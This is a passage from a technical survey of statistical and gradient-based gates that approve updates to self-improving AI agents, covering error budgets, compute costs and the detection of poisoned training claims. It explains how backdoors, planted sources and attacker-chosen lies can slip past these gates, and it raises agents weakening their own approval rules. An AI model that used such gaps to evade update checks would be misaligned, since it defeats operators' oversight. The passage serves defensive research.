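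However, PACE misses small improvements. Because each bet risks half the current stake, the stake tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than about 63% of the questions on which the two versions differ. A version that wins 55% of them is better than the old one, but the gate will usually reject it. Smaller bets would help, but they require more questions.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, mainly on school maths. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement hidden among many doubtful edits. A separate set of 120 questions then measured whether each accepted change was false (no gain in accuracy) or harmful (a loss):

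| Model | Rule | Changes kept per run | False | Harmful | Accuracy gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Keep every apparent gain | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 3B | Keep every apparent gain | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |

PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. The difference in accuracy gain for the larger model is within the noise of five runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did just as well here, so these results are better evidence for careful testing in general than for betting. With a milder harmful instruction, PACE gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18.

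In another experiment, the models' answers were partly random and there was no large improvement to find. The simple rule still kept 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE kept fewer than one change per run.

The experiments tested only prompt changes. The same bet would work on weight updates, since it needs only the two versions' answers, but how well is untested. The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so if a loop proposed one update every five hours and all of them were useless, PACE could accept nearly 90 a year without breaking its guarantee. The proof also doesn't cover changes shaped by earlier decisions on the same questions.

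### The Statistical Gödel Machine: one budget for the whole run

A *Gödel machine* is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of ever accepting a harmful change. Their Statistical Gödel Machine has a total error budget $\delta$, such as 10%, and gives round $t$ of $B$ the share

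$$\delta_t = \frac{\delta}{t\,(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1B)}.$$

The shares add up to $\delta$. In each round, the gate compares the old and new versions in $n$ paired trials whose differences lie between $-R$ and $R$. With $\hat\mu$ for the average improvement, it accepts only if

$$\hat\mu - 2R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_t)}{2n}} > 0.$$

This is *Hoeffding's bound*, which assumes the trials are independent and the range is correct, but nothing else about the shape of the distribution.

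If a loop makes 1,750 updates a year with a 10% error budget, each trial is one question, and the new version gains 2 percentage points, the first update needs about 22,000 questions to pass and the last about 59,000. The last update's error allowance is 1,750 times smaller than the first's, but the number of questions less than triples because it grows only with the logarithm of the allowance's inverse. The test needs so many questions mainly because the gain is so small.

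Wu and colleagues tested the gate on changes to training settings, not on language-model agents. On the image benchmark CIFAR-100, it accepted one of ten proposals, which raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 paired training runs. On ImageNet-100, it rejected a proposal that seemed to gain 2.9 points in short trial runs but lost 4.0 points in longer ones. The CIFAR-100 result depends on the assumed range, because with 30 pairs Hoeffding's bound can certify a gain of 5.5 points only if the two runs in a pair can't differ by more than about 14 points.

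Another version of the gate uses betting, but it carries the stake over from one proposal to the next, so a harmful proposal can pass on evidence from an earlier good one. Suppose the gate accepts a proposal when the stake is at least 10. If a good proposal raises the stake to 25 and a harmful one then lowers it to 12, the gate accepts both. The claimed guarantee therefore holds only if none of the earlier proposals was a real improvement. Restarting the stake at 1 for each proposal and dividing the error budget among the proposals would fix this.

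The guarantees also require a test setup that doesn't change, and they can fail when trials are correlated, since 100 near-copies of one question provide little more evidence than one. Wu and colleagues are therefore wrong in general to suggest that their certificates stay valid, only more cautious, when trials are correlated or conditions drift.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated policies that limit bad approvals within a moving window in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. When drift kept changing the ranking of the models, such a policy ended with a sensitivity and specificity of about 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. They concluded that automatic approval can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit, and suggested a full review by human experts every couple of years.

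### How many useful updates a strict limit allows

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates the most that any cut-off can achieve. If the scores of safe and harmful updates follow bell curves $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, a gate that accepts a share $\delta$ of harmful updates can accept at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Delta\right)$$

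of the safe ones, where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations into probabilities. Over 10,000 updates, Scrivens lets the false-acceptance rates add up to 1, so $\delta$ is 0.0001 each time. With the curves one standard deviation apart, the gate can accept only 0.33% of safe updates, or about 33 in 10,000.

This limit is much stricter than most operators would need, because it adds up the error rates as though every update were harmful. If only 10 of 10,000 updates are harmful, a gate can accept 10% of the harmful ones and still expect only one false acceptance. At that error rate, the same weak test accepts about 39% of the safe updates, or nearly 3,900.

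In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens also tested 18 learned gates on a simulated robot controller with 240 weights. None kept its total false acceptances bounded while continuing to accept useful changes, and one gate due for retraining every 50 steps rejected everything after step 42. About 81% of the random changes to this controller were unsafe, so unsafe changes were far more common than in a normal product's training loop.

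Scrivens's alternative is to verify one model and prove that every model within a certain distance of it is safe on the same scenarios. The gate then accepts any model within that distance without statistical error. But for a 7-billion-parameter language model, Scrivens had to estimate the constant that sets the safe distance, so the result was not a proof.

### The two-gate rule

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, take a different approach to reusing test data. Their rule has two conditions:

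- **Validation:** the error on a separate validation set must fall by more than $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ allows for sampling error and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- **Capacity:** the new model must belong to a family of models fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most $K$.

Capacity here means the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A family with large capacity can fit almost any data, so its good score is weaker evidence. With $n$ validation examples and failure probability $\delta$, the allowance $\varepsilon$ is roughly $\sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$.

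Because the allowance covers every model in the family at once, the gate can reuse the validation set for any number of updates, provided nobody used that set to choose the family or the thresholds. Under this condition, with high probability, every accepted update lowers the true error by at least $\tau$.

That guarantee also limits how long the agent can keep learning. If its error starts at 10% and $\tau$ is 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most ten updates before the error reaches zero. The guarantee also requires a very large validation set. If we use the number of weights as a rough measure of capacity, a LoRA adapter with 65,536 weights and an allowance of 1 percentage point would need over 600 million examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks usually generalise much better than such worst-case bounds imply, but an operator who relies on that loses the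 guarantee.

The capacity condition has little effect when an agent changes only its weights, because every update stays in the same family. It matters more for agents that can add new components. In either case, the agent must not be able to weaken the gate, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to prevent this when the agent can modify its own approval rules.

### When an opponent chooses the data

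These guarantees can still hold when an attacker plants training data. The validation condition in the two-gate rule holds for any model in the family, including one that an attacker helped to train. PACE's limit also holds if the attacker has learned nothing about the test questions. An update that makes the agent worse on trusted questions is therefore unlikely to pass.

The gate's guarantee covers only what the test questions measure, and a backdoor can leave performance on them intact. If an update makes the agent better at coding and also adds a backdoor, the gate can accept it without any statistical error, because the improvement on a coding test is real.

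The guarantees fail if the attacker can influence the test data, for instance because the gate's questions come from users' sessions, since the questions are then no longer independent examples of normal use. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial data from their guarantees, and Hoeffding's bound, used in the Statistical Gödel Machine, also requires independent trials.

Calibrated error rates offer even less protection against an attacker. A detection rate of 90% is an average over harmful updates the engineers made, but an attacker can look for a kind that passes and use it every time. The attacker also decides how often to try, and even if detection stayed at 90%, submitting 1,000 harmful updates instead of 10 would mean 100 false acceptances instead of one.

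## What each test costs and in what order to run them

An update waits while the gate tests it, so a live gate can only use tests that finish within the update cycle. Most of the computation consists of passes through the model. A *forward pass* computes the model's output probabilities for a text, and a *backward pass* then computes the gradient.

### The bill for one update

Take a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. A rank-8 LoRA adapter sits on four 4,096 by 4,096 blocks in each layer, which makes 32 × 4 × 65,536, or about 8.4 million adapter weights. The other assumptions are:

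- The reference set has 500 prompts of 300 tokens, each with a 200-token answer from the anchor model. That is 250,000 tokens, of which 100,000 belong to answers.
- The update comes from 1,000 training examples of 500 tokens each, or 500,000 tokens.
- The gate has one processor. It manages 200 trillion operations per second when reading text, and writes 5,000 tokens per second when answering many prompts at once.
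- Training continues with the same adapter in every cycle, so stored numbers about its weights keep their meaning.

A forward pass through the model's 7 billion weights takes about 14 billion operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. A backward pass for the adapter takes about as many, because the error signal still has to travel through the frozen weights, so the two together take 28 billion. Computing gradients for all 7 billion weights would raise the total to 42 billion.

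| Test | Work | Seconds | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored diagonal Fisher | 8.4 million weights, a few operations each | under 0.01 | 34 MB |
| KL divergence | 250,000 tokens × 14 billion | 17.5 | 26 GB |
| Gradient cosine | 250,000 tokens × 28 billion | 35 | 34 MB |
| New diagonal Fisher | The same, plus writing 100,000 tokens | 55 | 34 MB |
| New Kronecker Fisher | The same, plus inverting small matrices | over 55 | 17 GB |
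| Per-example gradients | 500,000 tokens × 28 billion | 70 | 17 GB if kept |
| Influence | 100 curvature products, plus trusted and per-example gradients | about 1,500 | 34 MB |

The KL divergence test stores the anchor model's probabilities for 128,256 possible tokens at each of the 100,000 answer positions, using two bytes per probability. If an update exceeds its budget, a binary search like STABLE's repeats the test up to five times, which takes up to 87.5 seconds. Hoy and Celik warn that this overhead may become significant in large deployments. A gate could instead use the quadratic formula to predict the right scale and then check it once, for a total of 35 seconds.

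A new Fisher estimate takes longer to compute than the KL divergence and is less accurate, so it makes no sense to compute one for a single update. It saves time only when the gate stores it and reuses it for many updates.

The full Fisher matrix is impractical to use. For all 7 billion weights, it has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill 98 million terabytes at two bytes each. Even the matrix for the adapter's 8.4 million weights would fill 141 terabytes, and factorising it for the score test would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 11 days.

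The gate can still compute the full-matrix result for a single update from the scores of the 500 reference answers. Storing the scores takes 500 × 8.4 million × 2 bytes, or 8.4 GB, and each test then takes well under a second.

The Kronecker approximation stores two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices for each of the 128 blocks, or 4.3 billion numbers. Restricting it to the adapter saves almost no memory, because one of the adapter's two thin matrices still has 4,096 inputs and the other still has 4,096 outputs.

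The influence test takes the most compute because it needs the inverse of the curvature matrix. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the standard way to avoid storing this matrix, which is to approximate its inverse by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. The table assumes 100 such products, each computed on 100 examples with twice the compute of a gradient. The total is 100 × 50,000 tokens × 56 billion operations per token, which takes 1,400 seconds. The result can be reused for every training example in the batch, but it must be recomputed when the weights change.

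*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) reports a setup time of 271 seconds per trained model, measured on a small model of particle-physics data. After that, estimating how a million training targets affected one prediction took 0.07 seconds. A live agent would have to repeat the setup after every update. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that Kronecker-based influence also has a long setup, which is worthwhile only when computing many scores. Its alternative samples slightly altered weights instead of inverting the curvature, and was about 100 times faster on the largest models tested.

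### Testing only part of the weights

A distance test on the adapter's weights covers every weight that changed if the update changes only the adapter. But when training changes every weight, as in Composer's loop, a test on selected layers can miss changes in the others.

Tests on individual examples depend much more on the choice of layer. Zhao and colleagues measured this for GradSentry using the F1 score, which is high only if a filter catches most of the poison and flags few clean examples. The output layer scored 99.8%, several blocks in the last layer scored about 99%, and adapter weights scored 18% to 27%. Some of the adapter tests were no better than a filter that flags every example, which scores 18.2% when 10% of the data is poisoned.

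*Random projection* compresses a long gradient into a short list of randomly weighted sums that draw on every weight. Inner products between these lists match those between the original gradients on average. Reducing the gradient of one 4,096 by 4,096 block to 4,096 numbers takes a projection matrix of 69 billion entries, or 137 GB. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a smaller form that compresses rows and columns separately. Reducing each from 4,096 to 64 also gives 4,096 numbers, but the two matrices take up only 1 MB.

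In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) instead chose the directions from the data and kept only the sign of each number, plus one scale per block. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut one example's gradient from 12.95 GB to 57.8 KB. Processing an example took 0.10 seconds, close to the 0.07 assumed above, although their time covers all the large weight matrices and excludes fitting the curvature.

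On GPT-2, the compressed gradients predicted the results of retraining better than rival compression methods did. On the larger models, Heo and colleagues could check only that the rankings resembled those from uncompressed gradients. The method needs shared projection matrices, which by their formula take up about 240 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model. That much memory is reasonable for an archive of millions of examples from a fixed model, but for a live batch of 1,000 it takes fewer computing resources to compute each gradient, take its inner product with the trusted gradient, and then discard the computed gradient.

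### FisherSketch: 66 GB in 16 KB

Sweeney built FisherSketch to estimate whether two datasets would change a model's output layer in similar ways. The gradient at that layer is the outer product of the layer's inputs $a$ and the errors $e$ in the predicted probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. With 128,256 tokens, a table of how the errors vary together has 16.4 billion entries and takes 66 GB per dataset.

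FisherSketch avoids the table by drawing random lists of plus and minus signs, $r$, $r'$, $q$ and $q'$. For each example it computes

$$\psi = (r^\top a)(q^\top e)(r'^\top a)(q'^\top e).$$

The product of the $\psi$ values for two examples equals, on average, the squared inner product of their gradients. FisherSketch computes $\psi$ with 4,096 sets of signs and averages each result over the dataset, which produces a 16 KB signature. The cosine between two signatures estimates the similarity of the corresponding Fisher matrices.

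FisherSketch took 4.7 seconds to compute a signature from 200 samples on an A100 processor. In a synthetic test with 2,000 samples per dataset, it took 2.8 seconds, while the exact calculation took 247 seconds. The exact method compares every pair of samples, so its work grows with the square of the sample size, and with only 50 samples FisherSketch was just 1.5 times faster. FisherSketch is also less accurate than the exact method. On an image classifier, the rank correlation between its estimated similarities and the exact ones was 0.79.

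Sweeney also used the signatures to pick the best of 24 datasets for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a given subject. FisherSketch was right 45.7% of the time, and a simpler comparison of the layer's inputs was right 46.3% of the time. But when the prompts were identical and only the answer word differed, the simpler comparison was right only 20% of the time, no better than chance, while FisherSketch was right 66.7% of the time. Poisoned data can likewise pair ordinary prompts with altered answers.

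A gate could compare each batch's signature with those of earlier batches to find unusual ones. It couldn't use the signature to tell harm from improvement, because the inner products are squared and two batches that push the weights in exactly opposite directions therefore have the same signature.

### A cycle of hours and a cycle of seconds

An evaluation suite's running time depends mostly on how long each task takes. If 500 questions each need a 2,000-token answer, the model writes a million tokens, which takes 200 seconds at 5,000 tokens per second. Coding tasks take longer because the agent has to run programs. A suite of 200 ten-minute tasks, run 50 at a time, takes 40 minutes.

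That is 13% of a five-hour cycle like Composer's. The KL divergence and gradient cosine add 52.5 seconds, or 0.3%. An operator with a five-hour cycle can therefore run both kinds of test on every update. The numerical tests are useful because they detect changes that the suite misses, and saving time is a poor reason to replace the suite with them.

Even the KL test is too slow for a ten-second cycle on one processor. Using 50 reference prompts would cut the time to 1.75 seconds but make the sampling error about three times as large. Eight processors could run the full test in about 2.2 seconds if they divided the work perfectly. The stored Fisher tests fit easily, but they underestimate large changes the most.

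A safer design lets a private copy of the agent learn every ten seconds while users keep the last approved version. Once an hour, the gate runs the full suite on the combined effect of 360 updates. This delays improvements for users but leaves time to run every test. If the combined update fails because of one bad step whose damage persists, the operator can find that step by testing the midpoint and repeatedly halving the remaining range. This takes about nine tests, provided the operator has kept the intermediate weights.

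### Cheap tests first, people last

For a five-hour cycle, a sensible order is:

1. Run the stored distance test, the KL divergence and the gradient cosine on every update.
2. Run the evaluation suite on every update that is still a candidate for release.
3. If any result is doubtful, compute per-example gradients, drop the suspect examples and test the recomputed update from the beginning.
4. If the doubt concerns effects that may last through many later updates, compute influence with curvature.
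5. Send what is still unresolved to a person, together with the results and the suspect examples.

A quick first test can refer an update for further testing, but it shouldn't approve one on its own. Suppose 10 of 10,000 updates are harmful, and the first test flags 8 of them along with about a fifth of all updates. The 40-minute suite catches 90% of the harmful updates it tests. If unflagged updates go live immediately, the average wait falls from 40 minutes to 8, but the suite catches an average of 7.2 harmful updates, compared with 9 if it tested every update.

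If every update goes through the suite and only the 20% flagged by the first test get the 25-minute influence test, the influence test adds five minutes to the average wait. A bad update that the first test misses will skip the influence test, but the suite can still stop it. The first test can reject an update outright when the file is corrupt or the weights are not valid numbers. An unusual score is a weaker reason to reject an update, because useful updates can be unusual too.

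Later tests should be calibrated separately, on clean updates that the first test flagged. These updates are likely to be unusual, so a cut-off that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on all clean updates may give a much higher rate on the flagged ones.

Random audits are a weak check on the first test. At 1,750 updates a year, auditing 5% of the unflagged ones takes about 70 full examinations a year. At the rates above, the audits would select a harmful update that the first test missed about once every 57 years. Running the first test on deliberately harmful updates, made in a separate copy of the system, measures the miss rate much faster.

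### When stored estimates go stale

The anchor model's probabilities stay valid as long as the anchor does, but a trusted gradient is computed for one set of weights and can be wrong after a single update. When the folder agent deletes immediately at the right rate of 0.1, its trusted gradient is zero. If an update raises the rate to 0.3, the gradient becomes 0.2, but a stored copy is still zero. Recomputing the gradient takes 35 seconds, so a five-hour loop should recompute it for every update.

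Fisher estimates can last longer. Gu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Merging Strengths via Joint Loss Estimation for LoRA-based Continual Learning*, use them to shrink each weight's change separately. With $F_{\text{old}}$ for the weight's accumulated Fisher information on earlier tasks and $F_{\text{new}}$ for the new task, they keep roughly the fraction

$$\frac{\lambda F_{\text{new}}}{F_{\text{old}} + \lambda F_{\text{new}}}.$$

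With $\lambda = 1$, a weight with values of 9 and 1 keeps a tenth of its change, and a weight with values of 1 and 9 keeps nine tenths. Gu and colleagues compared old Fisher values with recomputed ones as an image classifier learned ten tasks. The similarity never fell below 0.986. The two versions differed in accuracy by at most 0.28 points during training, and both finished at 80.67%. This is encouraging, but the method limits changes to sensitive weights, which probably helps the old values stay accurate. In Kwapong's fast-forgetting tests, a stored summary predicted damage much worse than a fresh calculation did.

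Recomputation can also take much longer than the 55 seconds in the table. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) reports times from 2.5 seconds for pruning a small image network to over 14 hours for an experiment with 22 text datasets. Recomputation can be slow partly because ordinary training software adds up gradients across a batch. To square each example's gradient separately, programmers often process examples one at a time.

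One shortcut for estimating the Fisher diagonal reuses a running average of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. Loading this average took less than a second. When a small image classifier learned a series of tasks with elastic weight consolidation, it reached 75.3% accuracy with the rescaled average, 61.5% with the unscaled average and 76.0% with the usual Fisher diagonal.

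The running average includes gradients computed at older weights. At Adam's usual setting, a gradient from 1,000 steps ago still counts 37% as much as a new one. But when Li and colleagues shortened the averaging window to about 20 steps, accuracy fell to 72.8%, so the noise from using fewer batches hurt accuracy more than the age of the gradients did. The bigger problem for a gate is that Adam's average describes the data the agent has just trained on, while the gate needs the sensitivity of the agent's reference behaviour.

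Using fewer reference examples is a better way to save time. Van de Ven recommends this over using a cruder formula, and *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses a fixed-size random batch for each new estimate. A gate could recompute the diagonal on 50 prompts every cycle, which takes about 5.5 seconds, and compare it with the diagonal stored for the same prompts. If the two differ by more than repeated estimates on unchanged weights do, the gate should recompute the full estimate before using it again.

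## Telling poison from legitimate news

Suppose an agent's model gives a probability of 0.9 to Moreau being the director of an agency and 0.001 to Ito. A user then tells the agent that the director is Ito. The claim's *surprise*, its negative log-probability, is −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats. The surprise is the same whether Ito took over last week or the user made up the claim, because the weights and the sentence are the same in both cases.

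*Benign novelty* is legitimate data that differs from what the model has learned. A gate that rejects anything unusual would block some of the agent's most useful updates. Some continual-learning methods instead train on the most surprising inputs, so they also select false data that surprises the model.

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested ways to tell poison from legitimate news. They gave small language models a stream of true and false claims and switched four acceptance checks on and off: surprise, conflict with what the original model believed, a judge's verdict, and a regression test on old knowledge. They did not test Fisher information, gradient alignment or influence functions, so applying their results to those tests requires further argument.

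### A stream of facts and lies

Most runs used Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the main comparisons were repeated on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model learned through a LoRA adapter from three kinds of claim:

- **True new facts:** 400 facts about 120 invented people, such as their birthplaces and professions.
- **Lies about invented people:** wrong values for other facts about the same people.
- **Known-fact lies:** false versions of real facts that the model already knew.

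The lies were split evenly between the two kinds. The stream had 171 lies at a poison rate of 30% and 400 at 50%. Every claim appeared twice, and the system processed 16 at a time.

The surprise-only learner trained on every claim with a surprise above 1 nat per token. At every poison rate, it learned 99–100% of the lies about known facts and 68–86% of the lies about invented people. A control learner trained on the same number of randomly chosen claims. About a quarter of each learner's training claims were lies, but the control learned 88.9% of the lies about known facts, compared with 99.5% for the surprise-only learner. Most of the damage therefore came from training on unchecked claims, and selecting them by surprise made it somewhat worse.

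Adding a judge that was always right solved the problem in this setting. At 30% poison, the model learned 86% of the true new facts and kept 98% of its old knowledge, compared with 80% and 93% for surprise alone. With simulated judges that were right 60% to 90% of the time, the model learned nearly every lie the judge approved and very few others.

### Why the regression test slowed learning without filtering lies

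After each batch of claims, the regression test measured how far the model's preference for the true answer over a false one had fallen on up to 200 known facts. If the fall was too large, the test restored the previous adapter. Metales and Grabenheinrich calibrated the test on clean streams, taking the 95th percentile of the drift there as the normal amount.

When the judge was right 70% of the time, the test undid more than half the batches. The share of true new facts learned fell from 67% to 40%, and the share of lies absorbed fell from 31% to 20%. But lies still made up 14.7% of the claims the model trained on, compared with 15.3% without the test. A lower learning rate would also have reduced both kinds of learning.

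The test contained only unrelated facts, and a lie about one agency's director barely changes the model's answers about anything else. It also scored whole batches, so undoing a batch threw away true claims along with the lies. Metales and Grabenheinrich note that a test built from facts close to each incoming claim might work better, but they didn't try one. Such a test would probably react to true corrections too, since its stored answers would be the old ones.

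They also tried a simplified version of the exact-match gate that Hoy and Celik built for STABLE. The gate undid any batch that lowered accuracy on known facts by more than 2 percentage points. At 50% poison, it undid 94 of 100 batches, so it protected old facts mainly by preventing the model from learning.

### What conflict with the prior detects

The *prior-conflict* check measures the gap between the claim's surprise and the surprise of the original model's own answer. For the agency, the model's answer is Moreau, with a surprise of 0.1 nats, so the gap is 6.8 nats. For an agency unknown to the model, its best guess might have a probability of 0.05 and the true name 0.02, so the gap is only 0.9 nats. Metales and Grabenheinrich held back any claim with a gap of at least 6 nats per token.

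The check has to use the original model as its anchor. In a pilot that used the current adapter instead, the check held back 46% of the true claims because the model became overconfident in patterns it had just learned.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) is a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a higher score than a randomly chosen truth. If three lies score 9, 7 and 3 and three truths score 8, 2 and 1, the lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it doesn't show what share of lies a gate would catch.

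The AUC for separating lies about known facts from true new facts was 0.83 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.82 for the larger one and 0.78 for Llama. With the cut-off at 6, the smaller Qwen model held back 76% of the lies and 27% of the truths. Lowering the cut-off to 4 raised these figures to 92% and 42%. With the check but no judge, the model absorbed 24% of the lies about known facts instead of nearly all of them. For lies about invented people, the AUC was about chance, at 0.49 to 0.50, because the model had learned nothing about those people that the lies could contradict.

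The check also barely distinguishes lies from corrections. Metales and Grabenheinrich added 100 *legitimate updates*, in which a fact the model had learned had since changed. The AUC for separating known-fact lies from these updates was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.56). The gate held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates.

A simpler score, the original model's confidence in its own answer, separated lies about known facts from true new facts about as well as the check did, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.88. That score doesn't depend on the claim, so the check seems to detect mostly that a claim concerns something the model already knows. An attacker who can run the model can also choose lies that pass the check.

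### The smallest possible error

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, give a formula for this problem. They study an agent that stores users' preferences in a memory, not in its weights, but the argument works for any score. Suppose a gate accepts a share $a$ of genuine changes and a share $b$ of planted ones. Its two error rates add up to

$$b + (1-a) = 1 - (a-b) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference between $a$ and $b$ that any rule based on that score can achieve. This is the *total variation distance* between the two groups' scores. If the scores have the same distribution, $\delta$ is zero, so every percentage point taken off one error rate goes onto the other.

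At a cut-off of 6, the prior-conflict check accepted 23% of the known-fact lies and rejected 75% of the legitimate updates. These two error rates add up to 98%, barely better than the 100% expected from deciding at random.

The experiment's design made a near-chance result almost inevitable. The known-fact lies and the updates both came from CounterFact, a collection of real facts paired with false alternatives. Metales and Grabenheinrich labelled some of the alternatives as lies and others as the new truth, so no score computed only from the claim and the original model should separate the two groups. Real news may be easier to recognise, since a new director is more likely to be a former deputy than a random person, but an attacker can also choose a plausible name.

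### Evidence from outside the model

The *evidence route* uses information the model lacks. If the prior-conflict check holds back a claim but a trusted source states the same thing, the system still learns the claim. The table shows results with a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time, trusted sources for half the true claims and a poison rate of 30%. Each cell lists results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in that order.

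| Checks | Known-fact lies believed, % | Updates learned, % | New facts learned, % | Lies per 1,000 claims trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 77 / 81 / 84 | 257 / 251 / 254 |
| Judge | 18 / 16 / 19 | 90 / 91 / 90 | 81 / 81 / 83 | 44 / 37 / 38 |
| Judge and prior conflict | 7 / 4 / 5 | 24 / 17 / 20 | 60 / 57 / 57 | 32 / 25 / 29 |
| Judge, prior conflict and evidence | 9 / 7 / 8 | 62 / 57 / 59 | 72 / 72 / 73 | 24 / 18 / 22 |

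When every true claim had a source, the smaller Qwen model learned 98% of the updates. The evidence route let in no lies in these runs, but only because the experiment assumed that no trusted source would support one.

Metales and Grabenheinrich then dropped that assumption. When an attacker planted matching sources for 10% of the known-fact lies, the number of lies per 1,000 training claims rose from 23 to 35. With planted sources for 30%, it rose to 65, compared with 41 for the judge alone. The model then believed 29% of the known-fact lies instead of 8%. When 30% of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, no lies got in, but the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%.

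Real judges made very different mistakes from simulated ones. The table gives the percentage of claims that two language models accepted when acting as judges:

| Claim | phi4 (14B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Known-fact lie | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5 | 0 |
| True new fact with a source | 99 | 65 |
| True new fact without a source | 0 | 0 |
| Legitimate update with a source | 30 | 40 |
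| Legitimate update without a source | 4 | 1 |

The judges rejected most updates even when given the source and a prompt stating that it was correct. Bypassing the judge through the evidence route raised the share of updates learned from 19% to 47% with phi4 and from 23% to 46% with Llama.

Stronger judges may be more likely to follow a source that contradicts their own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 13 models marked answers against deliberately falsified references. In the worst case, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it used its own knowledge instead of the reference. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 percentage points. A judge that follows its sources this closely would probably accept more legitimate updates, but a planted source would also fool it more easily.

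Knowing where a claim came from is only a partial substitute for evidence that it is true. Hossain and colleagues tested a filter that accepted changes only from the user's own messages. Attacks through outside documents succeeded 4.8% of the time, but attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time when a user pasted in a passage an attacker had written. Their own system sometimes asks the user to confirm a change, which is worthwhile when the burden of asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is below the error rate without asking. Asking the user makes sense for one person's preferences. If the weights serve everyone, the gate should ask someone other than the user who made the claim, such as an administrator at the agency.

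How to handle a true, unsourced claim about something unfamiliar remains unresolved. The judges rejected all such claims, and the prior doesn't help. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest keeping these claims in an erasable memory until several independent sources confirm them, counting copies of one source only once, but they haven't tested this.

### From surprise to gradients and influence

The argument about CounterFact also applies to Fisher, gradient and influence tests. If the lies and legitimate updates are made in the same way, they should produce the same range of gradients, distances and influence scores. A test can separate them only if it uses other information, which for these tests has to come from the reference set.

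In the agency example, if training lowers the probability of Moreau from 0.9 to 0.05 and raises that of Ito from 0.001 to 0.9, the KL divergence on that question is about 2.7 nats, whether or not the claim is true. If the question is one of 500 in the reference set and the other answers don't change, the average is only 0.005 nats. If the question isn't in the set, a KL or Fisher test may detect almost no change, like the regression test.

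A gradient test can do better, but only with an up-to-date reference. At the model's output scores, training on "Ito" has a gradient of +0.9 for Moreau and −0.999 for Ito. For a trusted example that still names Moreau, the corresponding values are −0.1 and +0.001. The inner product of the two gradients is about −0.09, which indicates a conflict. This result is misleading if Ito really has taken over, though it is correct if the claim is a lie. Once someone has checked the news and changed the trusted answer to Ito, the inner product becomes about +1.8, which correctly supports the update.

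An outdated reference misleads influence functions in the same way, with or without curvature.

These tests may still be useful against other kinds of poison. If a planted example weakens refusals, the trusted behaviour is still to refuse, so GradShield's comparison of "I" with "Sure" can detect the damage without using any recent facts. Telling poison from legitimate news is hardest when the correct behaviour has changed, for instance because a company now wants its folder agent to delete certain files without asking.

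### Direct evidence from gradients and influence scores

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a classifier could sort facts into novel, familiar and contradictory using simple statistics of the activations and gradients in each layer of GPT-2. The classifier was 94.7% accurate on facts from GPT-2's original training and 99.5% accurate on facts from recent fine-tuning. The contradictory facts were false rewrites from CounterFact, so the experiment shows that gradients can be used to detect a contradiction but doesn't test whether they can be used to tell a correction from a lie.

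Clemente and colleagues also found that contradictions severely damaged unrelated knowledge. Even 10 to 100 contradictory facts could reduce accuracy on old facts to below 60%. This seems to conflict with the finding that lies passed a regression test on unrelated facts. The results probably differ because Metales and Grabenheinrich mixed earlier claims into each training batch and penalised movement away from the original model on known facts. Without these protections, a distance test might detect contradictions more easily, but it would also detect true claims that contradict old facts.

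Research on *self-influence* has the same ambiguity. Self-influence estimates how much a training example affects the model's loss on that same example:

$$I_{\text{self}}(z) = g_z^\top C^{-1} g_z.$$

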